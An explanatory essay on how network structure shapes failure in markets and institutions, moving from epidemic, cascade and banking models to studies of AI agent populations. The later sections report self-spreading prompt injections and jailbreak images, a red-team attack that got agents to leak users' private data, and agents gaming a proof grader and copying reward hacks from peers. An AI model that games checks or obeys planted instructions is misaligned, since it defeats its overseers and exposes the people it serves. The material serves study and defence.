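# Resilience of social systems to highly capable AI agents

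## What is a resilient social system, and what do AI agents change?

Markets, online communities and public institutions are social systems. Their members depend on one another, so trouble at one member changes what the others can do. AI agents are joining these systems in large numbers. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions and deals with people or other agents with little step-by-step direction. It may order stock for a shop, answer customers, post in a forum or trade shares. Some of these agents will fail, and people will use others to harm the systems they work in. How far the damage spreads depends partly on how good the agents are and partly on who is connected to whom. Ecologists and engineers were studying the effects of such connections long before language models existed.

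### Members, connections and hubs

Firms that buy from each other form a network. In one town, a mill sells flour to forty bakeries, the bakeries sell bread to cafés and schools, and nearly everyone buys packaging from the same wholesaler. The firms are the network's members, and two firms are connected if one regularly buys from the other. A member's degree is its number of connections, so a bakery that deals with one mill, one wholesaler and six cafés has a degree of eight. The mill and the wholesaler are hubs, members with far more connections than most others. A few cafés and bakeries around one square that trade mainly among themselves form a cluster. Network structure is the whole pattern of who deals with, depends on or listens to whom.

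The diagram doesn't show how much each business depends on the others or what reserves it holds. A bakery cannot bake without flour, while a mill that loses one bakery gives up perhaps a fortieth of its sales, but the line between them doesn't show this difference. One bakery may also keep a month's flour and another only a day's. Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Modeling social resilience* that the pattern of connections alone is not enough to determine how robust a social system is, because its members differ in their roles, their knowledge and their standing with one another.

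### Withstanding a shock and recovering from it

Resilience is a system's capacity to keep working under a shock and to recover or adapt afterwards. Schweitzer and colleagues call the first part robustness and the second adaptivity. They stress that resilience requires both, because engineers often use "resilient" to mean only strong. In one of their examples, a reactor tank can withstand high pressure and heat, but if the pressure exceeds what its walls can bear, it explodes and cannot repair itself. People could build a new tank, but if that counted as recovery, every bridge rebuilt after a collapse would count as resilient.

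The Internet on 11 September 2001 comes close to the opposite case. The attacks on New York cut transatlantic cables that ended in the basement of the World Trade Center and disabled a nearby exchange point that handled 70 percent of transatlantic traffic. Yet users saw only minor disruption, and global routing was back to normal within a few hours, because traffic took other paths. The recovery depended on spare connections that somebody had already paid for.

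Schweitzer and colleagues turn the two parts into a score. Let r stand for robustness and p for the organisation's propensity to change, which rises with the number of different arrangements it could move into. Both run from 0 to 1. Then:

resilience = r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)

A sturdy team that stays as it is (r = 0.9, p = 0.1) scores 0.82. If the same team reorganises easily (p = 0.9), its score drops to 0.18, because it may abandon an arrangement that works. A fragile team that reorganises easily (r = 0.1, p = 0.9) also scores 0.82, because it can leave its bad state. This high score for a fragile team makes sense for a software project but is questionable for a hospital or a payment system, where downtime itself does harm.

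The formula is for teams of roughly a hundred people with a common goal. Its inventors say it does not apply to whole societies, which are systems of systems. The distinction between robustness and adaptivity does carry over to markets and institutions, as does a question they take from ecology: resilience of what, to what? For example, a town may be resilient to an earthquake but not to an epidemic.

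### Three routes to system-wide failure

Contagion is failure that spreads from one member of a system to another through their connections. If a mill burns down, for example, bakeries run out of flour and cafés then have no bread to sell. Such a chain of failures is called a cascade. Power grids are the standard technical example. When one part of a grid fails, its load shifts to the other parts, which may then overload too. Several large blackouts in the United States seem to have started small and grown this way. Researchers use formal models to work out when a cascade stops and when it spreads through the whole network.

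Common exposure can make organizations fail together even if they have no contact with each other. Suppose the forty bakeries use the same ordering software, and one night it turns every order for 100 kilos into an order for 10. The next morning all forty are short of flour, even though they don't trade with each other and the mill is working normally.

Imbalances that build up inside the system are harder to spot, because business looks excellent while they grow. The mill gives the bakeries sixty days to pay, the bakeries give the cafés sixty days, and trade expands on credit. Each firm's accounts are sound as long as the others pay. Then one café pays late, its baker gets nervous, and within a week everyone wants their money at once. A trivial delay does this much damage because so much debt has accumulated. Ecologists describe a related pattern, in which a system becomes more connected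 and tightly organised over the years, has fewer ways to respond, and eventually crashes and reorganises. Ecologists have mostly treated this cycle as a metaphor, but Schweitzer and colleagues report finding it in data on real organisations. They also describe a group of software developers in which one central developer took over most of the work of assigning tasks between late 2004 and early 2008. The group became less robust, the arrangement collapsed, and a more resilient one replaced it.

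Real crises mix these routes. A run on credit, for instance, also spreads through connections. The routes are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Cutting connections halts contagion but does nothing about shared software, and at the end of a credit boom it may cause the collapse.

Researchers can't destroy real mills to study the effects, so they use simulations. In an agent-based model, many simulated actors follow individual rules, and researchers observe the collective result. A modeller might program each of forty bakeries to reorder when stock falls below three days' worth and to look for another mill after two missed deliveries, then remove the mill and count how many bakeries are still open a month later. "Agent" here means any simulated actor, and many agent-based models contain no AI. These models are appealing because the collective result emerges from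 the individual rules instead of being programmed directly, but its quality therefore depends on the rules the modeller chose.

### Which properties of AI agents matter

People and firms build fragile networks even without software. AI agents differ from them in at least five ways that affect the three routes, and none of these differences is purely harmful.

AI agents are easy to copy. Training an advanced system is enormously expensive, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can spread that cost over millions of instances. Copying mainly increases common exposure, since every copy has the original's flaws. It can also produce a slow imbalance. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. If buyers cannot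 reliably tell normal machines from "mutants" that multiply faster, the mutants take over, until all economic activity consists of machines making machines and human consumption falls to zero. This is a theoretical extreme, not a forecast. In ordinary conditions, copying also provides spare capacity, because an operator can replace a failed agent within moments. This helps when a server crashes, but not when the failure comes from an error that the replacement shares.

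Even agents that are not copies may run on the same underlying model, and agents on similar models tend to err together. A bank's assistant and a retailer's purchasing agent can come from different companies and still misread the same sentence in the same way, though a network diagram would show them as unconnected. According to Hadfield and Koh, if AI agents shop on people's behalf and sometimes choose badly, prices can still reflect what people want, provided that each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents all lean towards the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them all, the errors add up and prices no longer reflect what people want. However, a developer who repairs a shared model repairs every agent that runs on it.

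The speed of AI agents affects both contagion and the unwinding of imbalances. A human purchasing manager who receives an absurd order may wait a day before acting on it, but agents that respond to one another in seconds leave nobody time to cut the connection. Fast agents could also shorten recovery, which would raise resilience as ecologists often measure it, by the inverse of the time a system takes to return to near normal. Rerouted traffic did this for the Internet in 2001. Whether agents do the same depends on how they respond in the first few seconds, not only on how fast they are.

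People can keep up with only a limited number of suppliers, colleagues or friends, which limits most people's degree. AI agents don't have this limit, so an ordinary member of the network could come to have as many contacts as a hub. More connections create more paths for contagion, but they also provide more alternatives when a supplier fails, which is what adaptivity consists of. Hadfield and Koh expect easier search to increase competition between sellers. They also caution that agents searching at the same time may crowd the same few options, and that the value of a wide search depends on how accurately the agent represents the person it searches for. In a model by the economist Liang, "AI clones" look for partners among an infinite population of other clones, but each represents its human slightly wrongly. Once enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in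 person than by relying on their clones.

Finally, AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks with little direct oversight. This matters most for imbalances, because a small error in how an agent grants credit or reorders stock can accumulate over weeks if no one checks the intermediate steps. By the time someone discovers the error, there will be a large imbalance to correct. The same independence could keep essential work going when staff are ill or cut off, so it may well make a system more robust to that kind of shock while making a later one from accumulated errors more likely.

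### What experts make of the risk

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues call several of these concerns "network effects", meaning that small changes in the agents' properties, or in how they are connected, can dramatically change how the whole group behaves. Of their three examples, error propagation is the same as contagion, and "homogeneity and correlated failures" corresponds to common exposure. The third, network rewiring, is a change in the connections themselves, which agents with no limit on their contacts could make far more often than people do. Slow imbalances fit better under another of their headings, "destabilising dynamics", which covers feedback loops and abrupt transitions among systems that adapt to one another.

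Network effects are one of seven risk factors in the report. These factors can lead to miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) or collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market). The factors are largely independent of the agents' exact incentives. A developer could therefore give every agent the right goal and still end up with a network that fails, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal the problem. The report classifies and illustrates possible failures but does not establish how likely they are.

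*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on the likelihood of harm from 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts gave one set of estimates assuming no additional efforts against AI risk and another assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts.

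"Multi-agent risks" was one of the 24, and 109 of the experts counted it among their fields. It was not among the five with the highest expected severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the panel on average put the chance of catastrophe from multi-agent risks at between 5 and 10 percent.

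That figure deserves some suspicion. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher odds than practised forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their peers. But the ranking may understate the role of networks. The category combines cascades with conflict and collusion, and the classification behind the survey puts each risk under a single heading, so a cyberattack that spreads from agent to agent might well be counted only as a cyberattack. One respondent called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate danger. Another feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off, which is a worry more about recovery than about the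 first shock.

*AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026), a smaller Delphi study, asked 63 experts about coordinated networks of AI agents that have persistent identities across platforms and adapt to how people respond. The panel rated 29 of 41 threats as likely within two years, but it expected a gradual erosion of the information environment more than stolen elections. It also rated 39 countermeasures and found none that was both effective and feasible. The most effective ones, such as making platforms liable or requiring proof that an account belongs to a person, scored low on feasibility, more for political than technical reasons.

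## Which network structures contain a failure, and which spread it?

When one member of a network fails, its neighbours may lose a route through it, catch its fault, copy its decision or go unpaid. Researchers have modelled these effects separately, mostly with the Internet, epidemics and banks in mind. The models differ on whether more connections help. The same structure can protect a network from one kind of failure and expose it to another, and sometimes whether it helps or harms depends only on the size of the shock.

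### Random losses and attacks on hubs

The simplest test of a network's structure is to remove members and see whether the rest can still reach one another. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) ran this test on two artificial networks, each with 10,000 members and 20,000 connections, or an average of 4 connections per member. In the first, they placed the connections at random, so most members had close to 4. They built the second by adding members one at a time and making each newcomer more likely to connect to members that already had many connections. This produces a few hubs with very many connections and a large majority of members with few. Such a network is called scale-free, because the number of members with k connections falls off as a power of k and no number of connections is typical.

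Albert and colleagues first measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two members. When they removed 5 percent of the hub network at random, the average stayed the same, because nearly all the removed members had few connections and lay on few of the shortest paths. When they removed the best-connected 5 percent, the average doubled. In the even network, it made little difference which members they removed.

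They also tracked the largest group of members that could still reach one another. Under random losses, the hub network shrank slowly as single members dropped off. Under attack, it broke into small pieces once 18 percent of members were gone, while the even network broke up at 28 percent. The paper reports the same 28 percent for random losses in the even network, which seems to conflict with standard theory. A random network holds together as long as the survivors keep more than one connection each on average, so a network that starts with an average of four connections per member should withstand random losses of up to 75 percent. The difference between random losses and attack in the hub network doesn't depend on that figure.

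Real networks showed the same contrast between random failure and targeted attack. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, randomly removing 2.5 percent of them, far more than the 0.33 percent failure rate of routers at the time, left the average path length unchanged. Removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it, and the network fell apart when about 3 percent were removed this way. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up when the best-connected 6.7 percent were removed.

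The members in this test are passive. Survivors don't overload when traffic shifts to them, and they don't look for new partners, so a real network could do worse or better than the test suggests.

### Faults that pass from neighbour to neighbour

Removing a member in that test does not directly harm its neighbours, whereas a computer virus infects them. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used a standard epidemiological model in which every member is either healthy or infected. Infected members pass the fault to healthy neighbours at one rate and recover at another, after which they can catch it again. The infection rate divided by the recovery rate is the spreading rate, λ. The fault dies out below a threshold value of λ and persists above it.

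If all members have about the same degree, the threshold is 1 divided by the mean degree. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated such a network with a mean degree of 6. The formula predicts a threshold of 0.167, and they found 0.164.

Hubs change the calculation. Let Θ be the chance that a randomly chosen connection leads to an infected member. A member with degree k has k chances of catching the fault, so the infected share of such members settles at

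ρ(k) = λkΘ / (1 + λkΘ)

Θ is itself an average of these shares, but an average over connections. A member with 22 connections sits at the end of 22 of them and so counts 22 times. While the fault is rare, ρ(k) is close to λkΘ. Putting this into the average gives Θ ≈ λΘ × (mean squared degree / mean degree). The fault can keep itself going only if λ exceeds

threshold = mean degree / mean squared degree

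*Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* gives this formula and notes that it has the same form when members become immune after recovering.

In a network of 100 members who all have degree 4, the mean squared degree is 16 and the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If 90 members instead have degree 2 and the other 10 have degree 22, the mean degree is still (90 × 2 + 10 × 22)/100 = 4. But the mean squared degree rises to (90 × 4 + 10 × 484)/100 = 52, and the threshold falls to 4/52, or about 0.077. A fault with a spreading rate of 0.1 would die out in the first network and persist in the second, though both have the same number of connections. The 10 hubs in the second network have 55 percent of the connection ends, so they catch the fault early, and each can then pass it to 22 neighbours.

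As a scale-free network grows, its mean squared degree grows without limit and the threshold for a fault to persist falls towards zero. Even very weak faults can then survive, though they reach few members. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks in which each new member makes three connections. Their approximation gives an infected share of about 7 percent at a spreading rate of 0.1 and about 0.25 percent at 0.05. This matched a puzzling pattern in records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Typical strains infected only a tiny fraction of computers but lasted six to fourteen months, even though anti-virus software usually appeared within days or weeks.

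The formula is an approximation that treats all members of equal degree as interchangeable. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, point out that it is exact only if the connections constantly reshuffle. When connections stay fixed and members can catch the fault again, the threshold can vanish even in networks with milder hubs, for which the formula gives a positive value, because a hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting one another. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* shows that high clustering can have the opposite effect, giving a network with hubs a positive threshold however large it grows. So 0.077 is a good guide to the direction and rough size of the effect, but an engineer shouldn't treat it as a safety limit.

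### Decisions that need several neighbours

In the epidemic model, each contact carries its own risk, whatever the other neighbours are doing. Many decisions depend instead on the share of neighbours who have changed. A café owner who hears that one of ten friends has left a supplier may ignore it, but will probably pay attention when four have. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each member a threshold φ, and a member changes permanently once at least that fraction of its neighbours has changed.

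With φ = 0.18, a member with five neighbours changes as soon as one of them does, since one fifth is more than 0.18. A member with six neighbours doesn't, since one sixth is less. Watts calls members whom a single neighbour can tip "vulnerable". A small disturbance can only travel from one vulnerable member to the next, at least at first, so everything depends on whether vulnerable members form a connected group that runs through the whole network. They do when

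sum over all k of k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k) > z

where p(k) is the share of members with degree k, v(k) is the chance that such a member is vulnerable, and z is the mean degree. If both sides are divided by z, the left becomes the average number of onward connections from a vulnerable member whom the change has just reached. A cascade grows if this number is above 1. In a random network with φ = 0.18, it is about 1.7 at a mean degree of 4 and about 0.1 at a mean degree of 10.

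Large cascades therefore occur only when members have an average of roughly 1 to 6 neighbours in this case. Below 1, the network consists of scattered fragments, so a change can't spread far. Above 6, most members have so many neighbours that a change in one isn't enough to change them.

Near the lower end of this range, cascades come in all sizes, and small ones are common. Near the upper end, nearly every disturbance dies out at once, but very occasionally one reaches the connected group of vulnerable members. Once that group changes, members whom no single neighbour could move have several changed neighbours, so they change too. In 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 members with a mean degree of 6.14, Watts saw one large cascade, which spread to the entire network. The shock that started it looked no different from the other 999. Operators could therefore watch such a network absorb shocks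 for years and learn almost nothing about whether it was safe.

More connections help a fault spread if it passes by simple contact, but beyond a point they hinder a fault that spreads to a member only after a certain share of its neighbours have failed. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the two cases in networks where members have similar numbers of connections. Simple spreading becomes global when the spreading rate λ is above 1 divided by the mean number of connections, while Watts's cascades require the threshold share φ to be below that same value. Whether an extra connection is dangerous therefore depends on how members respond to their neighbours.

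Variety among members can make cascades more or less likely, depending on what varies. When Watts gave members different thresholds around the same average, cascades occurred over a wider range of network densities, because some members with low thresholds had enough connections to pass the change on. When he gave them very unequal numbers of connections, the network withstood random shocks better, because the easily tipped members had few neighbours to influence. Hubs were still the most effective starting points for a cascade in sparse networks, but had little advantage near the upper end of the density range.

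Watts's model starts with a tiny disturbance, affecting at most one member in a thousand in his simulations. If enough members change at once, as they might after an update to a shared AI model, a cascade can start even where the formula predicts none.

### Losses that pass through debts

A default on a debt causes a loss of a definite size, so a creditor's reserves can absorb part of it. It is still hard to work out which banks fail, because what one bank can pay depends on what others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved for all the payments at once. In their model, each bank pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to their claims. They proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, it is unique.

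Bankruptcy costs can make the total damage from an investment loss much larger than the loss itself. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) gives a small example. Bank B owes bank A 1. A also has investments of 0.5, so it is worth 1.5. If B's investments fall from 1.5 to 0.5, B can pay only 0.5 and A is worth 1. But if lawyers and forced sales consume another 0.5 when B goes bankrupt, A gets nothing. Its worth falls to 0.5, and it may fail to pay its own creditors.

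In another of their examples, each bank has an equity cushion of 2 and has lent 10 to other banks. A failed bank pays nothing to at least one of its creditors. If each bank spreads its loans over four borrowers, each borrower owes 2.5, so one default wipes out a creditor's cushion and the creditor fails too. With ten borrowers, each owes only 1, and the cascade stops at once. But if all the banks hold similar investments, the fall in value that ruins the first bank may also use up the second bank's cushion. A loss of 1 would then ruin the second bank, so having ten borrowers would no longer protect it. Jackson and Pernoud cite evidence that banks with similar investments are also much more likely to lend to each other, so banks exposed to each other's defaults tend to be exposed to the same investment losses too.

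Spreading debts also stops helping when the shock is large enough. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, consider n identical banks. Each earns a and must first pay v to senior creditors such as depositors, which leaves a surplus of a − v. One bank then suffers a loss. If interbank debts are large, the critical size of that loss is

n(a − v)

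the surplus of all the banks put together.

Suppose ten banks have a surplus of 1 each, and each owes other banks 15. The critical loss is 10. The number of banks that fail, including the first, depends on how they have arranged the debts:

| Who owes whom | One bank loses 6 | One bank loses 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank owes only the next one in a ring | 5 fail | 10 fail |
| Each bank owes all nine others equally | 1 fails | 10 fail |
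| Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each | 5 fail | 5 fail |

With a loss of 6, the first bank uses up its own surplus of 1 and is 5 short. In the ring, it passes the whole shortfall to one creditor, which covers 1 and passes on 4. This continues until five banks have failed and the sixth covers the last 1. In the dense network, the first bank owes the other nine equally, so each loses about 0.56 and survives. All ten surpluses combined can't cover a loss of 12, and the dense network goes from the best arrangement to one of the worst. The separate groups do badly against the smaller loss but best against the larger one.

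Separation saves banks partly by shifting losses to depositors. When a loss of 12 hits the dense network, the ten banks absorb 10 and depositors lose 2. In the separated system, only five banks share the same loss. They absorb 5, and depositors lose 7. The better structure therefore depends on whether the goal is to limit bank failures or protect savings.

*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) distinguishes two ways organisations can be more connected. Integration is how much of an organisation's value depends on others, and diversification is how many others that dependence is spread across. In the paper's model, organisations hold shares in one another, and any organisation whose value falls below a certain level suffers a sudden extra loss. For example, an airline that can't pay for fuel loses the income from all its flights.

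Systems are most fragile when organisations have a moderate number of partners and are moderately integrated. With few partners, a failure can ruin a close partner but can't spread far. With a moderate number, it can do both. With very many, no single partner matters enough to pull another down. More integration exposes organisations more to each other's failures, but it also makes a first failure less likely because each organisation depends less on its own investments. Elliott and colleagues also simulated a core of large organisations surrounded by small ones, as in interbank lending. When the core was weakly integrated, the failure of a small organisation brought down at most one core member. Failures spread widely at middling levels of integration, but the core resisted them at high levels.

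### Two networks that need each other

Until about 2010, most researchers studied one network at a time, according to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). But power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version 2010) models two such networks, A and B. Each member of A depends on exactly one member of B, and vice versa. A member works only if its partner works and it can still reach the main connected group of its own network.

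The cascade starts with random losses in A, which disable their partners in B. The losses also cut some healthy members of A off from A's main group, so these members and their partners fail too. The resulting gaps in B are in places unrelated to the structure of A, so a different set of members loses contact with B's main group. Their partners in A then fail, and the damage passes back and forth between the networks until no more members fail.

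Two linked random networks with the same mean degree hold together only if the share of members that surv ​ives the initial failure is at least 2.4554 divided by that degree. At a mean degree of 4, this share is 61 percent, so a random loss of 39 percent destroys both networks. A single random network with the same mean degree would hold together until it had lost 75 percent of its members. As losses rise, the main group in a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas the linked pair still has about 31 percent of its members working at the critical point and almost none just beyond it.

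Hubs protect a single network from random losses, but they make two interdependent networks, A and B, more vulnerable. A hub in A may depend on a poorly connected member of B, and it fails when that member loses its last connection. If the mean degree stays the same, having a few members with very many connections also means that more members have very few, and those are easy to cut off.

The assumption that everyone has exactly one irreplaceable partner is restrictive. It doesn't hold for a hospital with its own generator, and giving each member a second supplier would weaken the result. The assumption is much more realistic where thousands of software agents can't work without one payment service.

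### Members that reason, rewire and act within seconds

AI agents break several of these assumptions. The random losses in the first model represent accidents, but an agent that can study the network can choose its targets. Counting connections may not be enough to find the best target. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, when debts are unsecured and shocks are large, the most dangerous bank is the one closest to all others on a special measure of distance, and popular rankings of importance may miss it. Reasoning can also help the defence. An agent that checks a suspicious message before forwarding it lowers the spreading rate. Unlike the members in Watts's model, an agent could also notice that five of its neighbours run on the same AI model and count their agreement as one piece of evidence instead of five.

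Beliefs can cause failures without any outside loss. In an example from Jackson and Pernoud, two banks owe each other 1, have no other assets, and recover nothing if the other defaults. Both pay and survive if each expects payment, but if each expects default, neither can pay and both fail. Agents that predict one another's behaviour could settle on either outcome, and we can't tell which from the map of debts alone. A cleverer member may also try to become more dangerous. Elliott and colleagues show in the 2012 version of their paper that an organisation hoping for a rescue can gain by making its own failure more likely and more costly to its partners.

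Every model here takes the connections as given while the failure unfolds. If agents that have lost a hub all switch to the best-connected survivor, they create another hub. Their choices may also be bad for everyone else. In a working-paper version by Acemoglu and colleagues, banks pick their own links and consider the effect on their immediate creditors but not on the rest of the network, so the network they form may be inefficient for society. Fast rewiring makes the epidemic formula more accurate, because the formula assumes that connections are constantly reshuffled. Such rewiring could also move a population into or out of Watts's middle range within a day.

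The effect of speed is easiest to see in the epidemic model, where only the ratio of infection to recovery matters. If agents pass on faults ten times faster and also recover ten times faster, the outcome is the same but arrives sooner. But if faults spread ten times faster while human engineers repair them at the old pace, a spreading rate of 0.02 becomes 0.2. That is well above the threshold of 0.077 in the network with ten hubs, though still below the threshold of 0.25 in the even one. The other models don't represent time realistically. In the interdependent networks, a collapse close to the critical point takes many rounds, so the time left to intervene depends on how long each round lasts.

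| Structure | Shock | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A few large hubs | Random losses | The network shrinks slowly and stays connected |
| A few large hubs | Attack on the hubs | It breaks up after losing 18 percent of members |
| Hubs, same mean degree as an even network | Fault that spreads by contact | The threshold falls, from 0.25 to 0.077 in the example |
| Mean degree between about 1 and 6 (φ = 0.18) | One member changes its decision | The whole network can follow, very rarely near the upper end |
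| Dense, evenly spread debts | Loss below the banks' combined surplus | Only the first bank fails |
| Dense, evenly spread debts | Loss above the combined surplus | All banks fail |
| Weakly linked groups of banks | Loss above the combined surplus | Failures stay largely in one group, and depositors lose more |
| Two interdependent networks, mean degree 4 | Random loss of 39 percent | Both collapse abruptly |

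## Do failures spread between AI agents in practice?

The epidemic formula assumes that members of a network pass faults to one another. Only experiments and observation can show whether AI agents do this. When many agents fail together, the fault may have spread between them, or they may have shared a tendency from the start that would have made each fail alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) draws this distinction for groups of agents that agree on a wrong answer, either because they run on the same model or because some give up correct answers to fit in with the group.

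Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the same task to agents that have no contact with each other. Few of the experiments so far include this comparison.

### Outbreaks in simulated populations

In 2024, two teams showed that a harmful input could spread through a population of agents without further help from the person who planted it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated a small town where 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs. One agent started with a prompt that included an instruction to pass the prompt on. The prompt reached every agent after about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. In a variant where the agents' memory systems gave the prompt no special weight, it soon died out.

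In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave a doctored image to one agent in simulated populations of up to a million. Harmful behaviour spread to nearly all the agents within 27 to 31 rounds of chat. A larger population offers little protection because the number of carriers multiplies each round. The researchers calculated that spreading through a billion agents would take only about 14 rounds more than spreading through a million. They also derived that, in this setting, the outbreak dies out if the chance of passing the image on in a chat is at most twice the chance of recovering in a round.

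Both studies show contagion, since an agent had to receive the harmful input before it misbehaved. But the conditions were unusually favourable to spread. Every agent could meet every other, and because all the agents in a simulation ran on the same model, an image that worked on one worked on nearly all of them. A population running on different models might have included some agents that resisted.

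### A live network at Microsoft

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a more realistic test. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had spent weeks on an internal platform where they posted in forums, exchanged private messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. They ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. The researchers attacked this network and report four network-level risks.

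One risk in groups of AI agents is called propagation. In one test, a single malicious message reached all six agents in a group, and each agent gave away private data about the person it worked for before passing the message on. The message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. By then it had triggered over 100 calls to the language models, which the agents' owners paid for.

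In a test of what Microsoft calls amplification, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, though the agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented evidence, and one that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

Trust capture exploits agents' attempts to verify a request. When agents tried to check a suspicious request, fake accounts run by the attacker confirmed it, and many agents then handed over private information. Some refused, and one said that "a chorus is not a credential". The fourth risk, invisibility, arises when an attacker works through an unsuspecting agent. In one test, such an agent obtained another person's medical schedule and other sensitive details in five messages and relayed them to the attacker.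 The agent that disclosed them could not have known who was behind the request, and only someone able to trace messages across the whole network would have seen the attack.

The message that passed through six agents is a clear case of contagion, although all six also had to be willing to obey a stranger. Trust capture looks more like a weakness that many agents shared, because the attacker approached each victim directly. The false accusation falls in between, since agents did adopt one another's claims, but a few manipulated accounts were responsible for much of the spread.

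These are case studies, so they show what can happen but not how often. Microsoft doesn't say how many agents it tried to deceive with fake accounts, and the chain of six is short for a network of more than 100.

The researchers also saw some agents begin to defend the network without being told to. One repeatedly warned others about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Evidently, caution can spread through the forum just as a false accusation can. Microsoft gives no figure for how much this reduced the attacks' success.

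### A shortcut in a research swarm

Six researchers at Google DeepMind set out to study how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics, but some of the agents cheated. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, as Constantin reported in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026). The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and were instructed not to cheat. They could communicate on a public board or in private messages. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a solution, the system added it to a library that every agent could read.

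In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. One agent then got stuck and found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproved conjectures as proved. Within 27 minutes, the shortcut had spread through the library and no problems were left to solve. Only 14 percent of the agents cheated. About a quarter objected by auditing other agents' work, refusing to take part or filing complaints.

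Because the agents all drew on the same set of problems, the small minority that cheated was enough to use up the 34 that remained, even though more agents objected than cheated. This outbreak would look minor in the epidemic models, which measure an outbreak by the share of members infected.

The timing suggests that agents copied the shortcut from the library, since the rush followed an hour of honest work. But they might also have found it independently. The first 37 problems were presumably the easier ones, so many agents would have got stuck at about the same time, and agents running on the same model might well look for a shortcut in the same place. We can't tell from a single run how many would have found the flaw without the library. A shared disposition to cheat can't fully explain the rush either, because most of the agents ran on the same model and didn't cheat.

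*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tests how reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended, spreads in teams of coding agents. The agents seldom cheated this way when they worked alone, but once the team's shared record contained one accepted cheat, more followed. Agents copied the cheat far less often if it was marked as rejected, if its acceptance had later been reversed, or if it had no label. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record.

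So the agents were responding less to the method than to the news that it had worked. DeepMind's library would have given them this news, because it contained only solutions that the grader had accepted. The finding about reversed acceptances suggests that correcting the record promptly could slow the copying. It is still unknown how often a first cheat arises in teams outside the laboratory.

Peers don't influence all models equally. In the randomised experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents had a chance to cheat after contact with a peer that was silent, dishonest or honest. The shares that cheated were:

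| Model | Silent peer | Dishonest peer | Honest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models together | 62.9% | 66.2% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek | 78.3% | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen | 78.3% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Two Claude models | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The overall rate changed little, but the models differed in how much their peers affected them. Claude never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did, regardless of their peers. How often DeepSeek agents cheated depended heavily on whether their peers were honest. An honest peer lowered DeepSeek's cheating rate more than a dishonest one raised it, though the rate was already 78.3 percent and so had less room to rise than to fall. The differences for Qwen point the same way but are small enough to be chance.

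A network of mixed models could therefore contain some agents that resist a bad example, some that cheat without one, and some that copy whichever peer they meet. An observer who saw several agents cheat after a first case would probably overestimate how much the cheating had spread between them, since some would have cheated anyway.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also damage a system because people have given them conflicting instructions. In the main experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same model had to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models.

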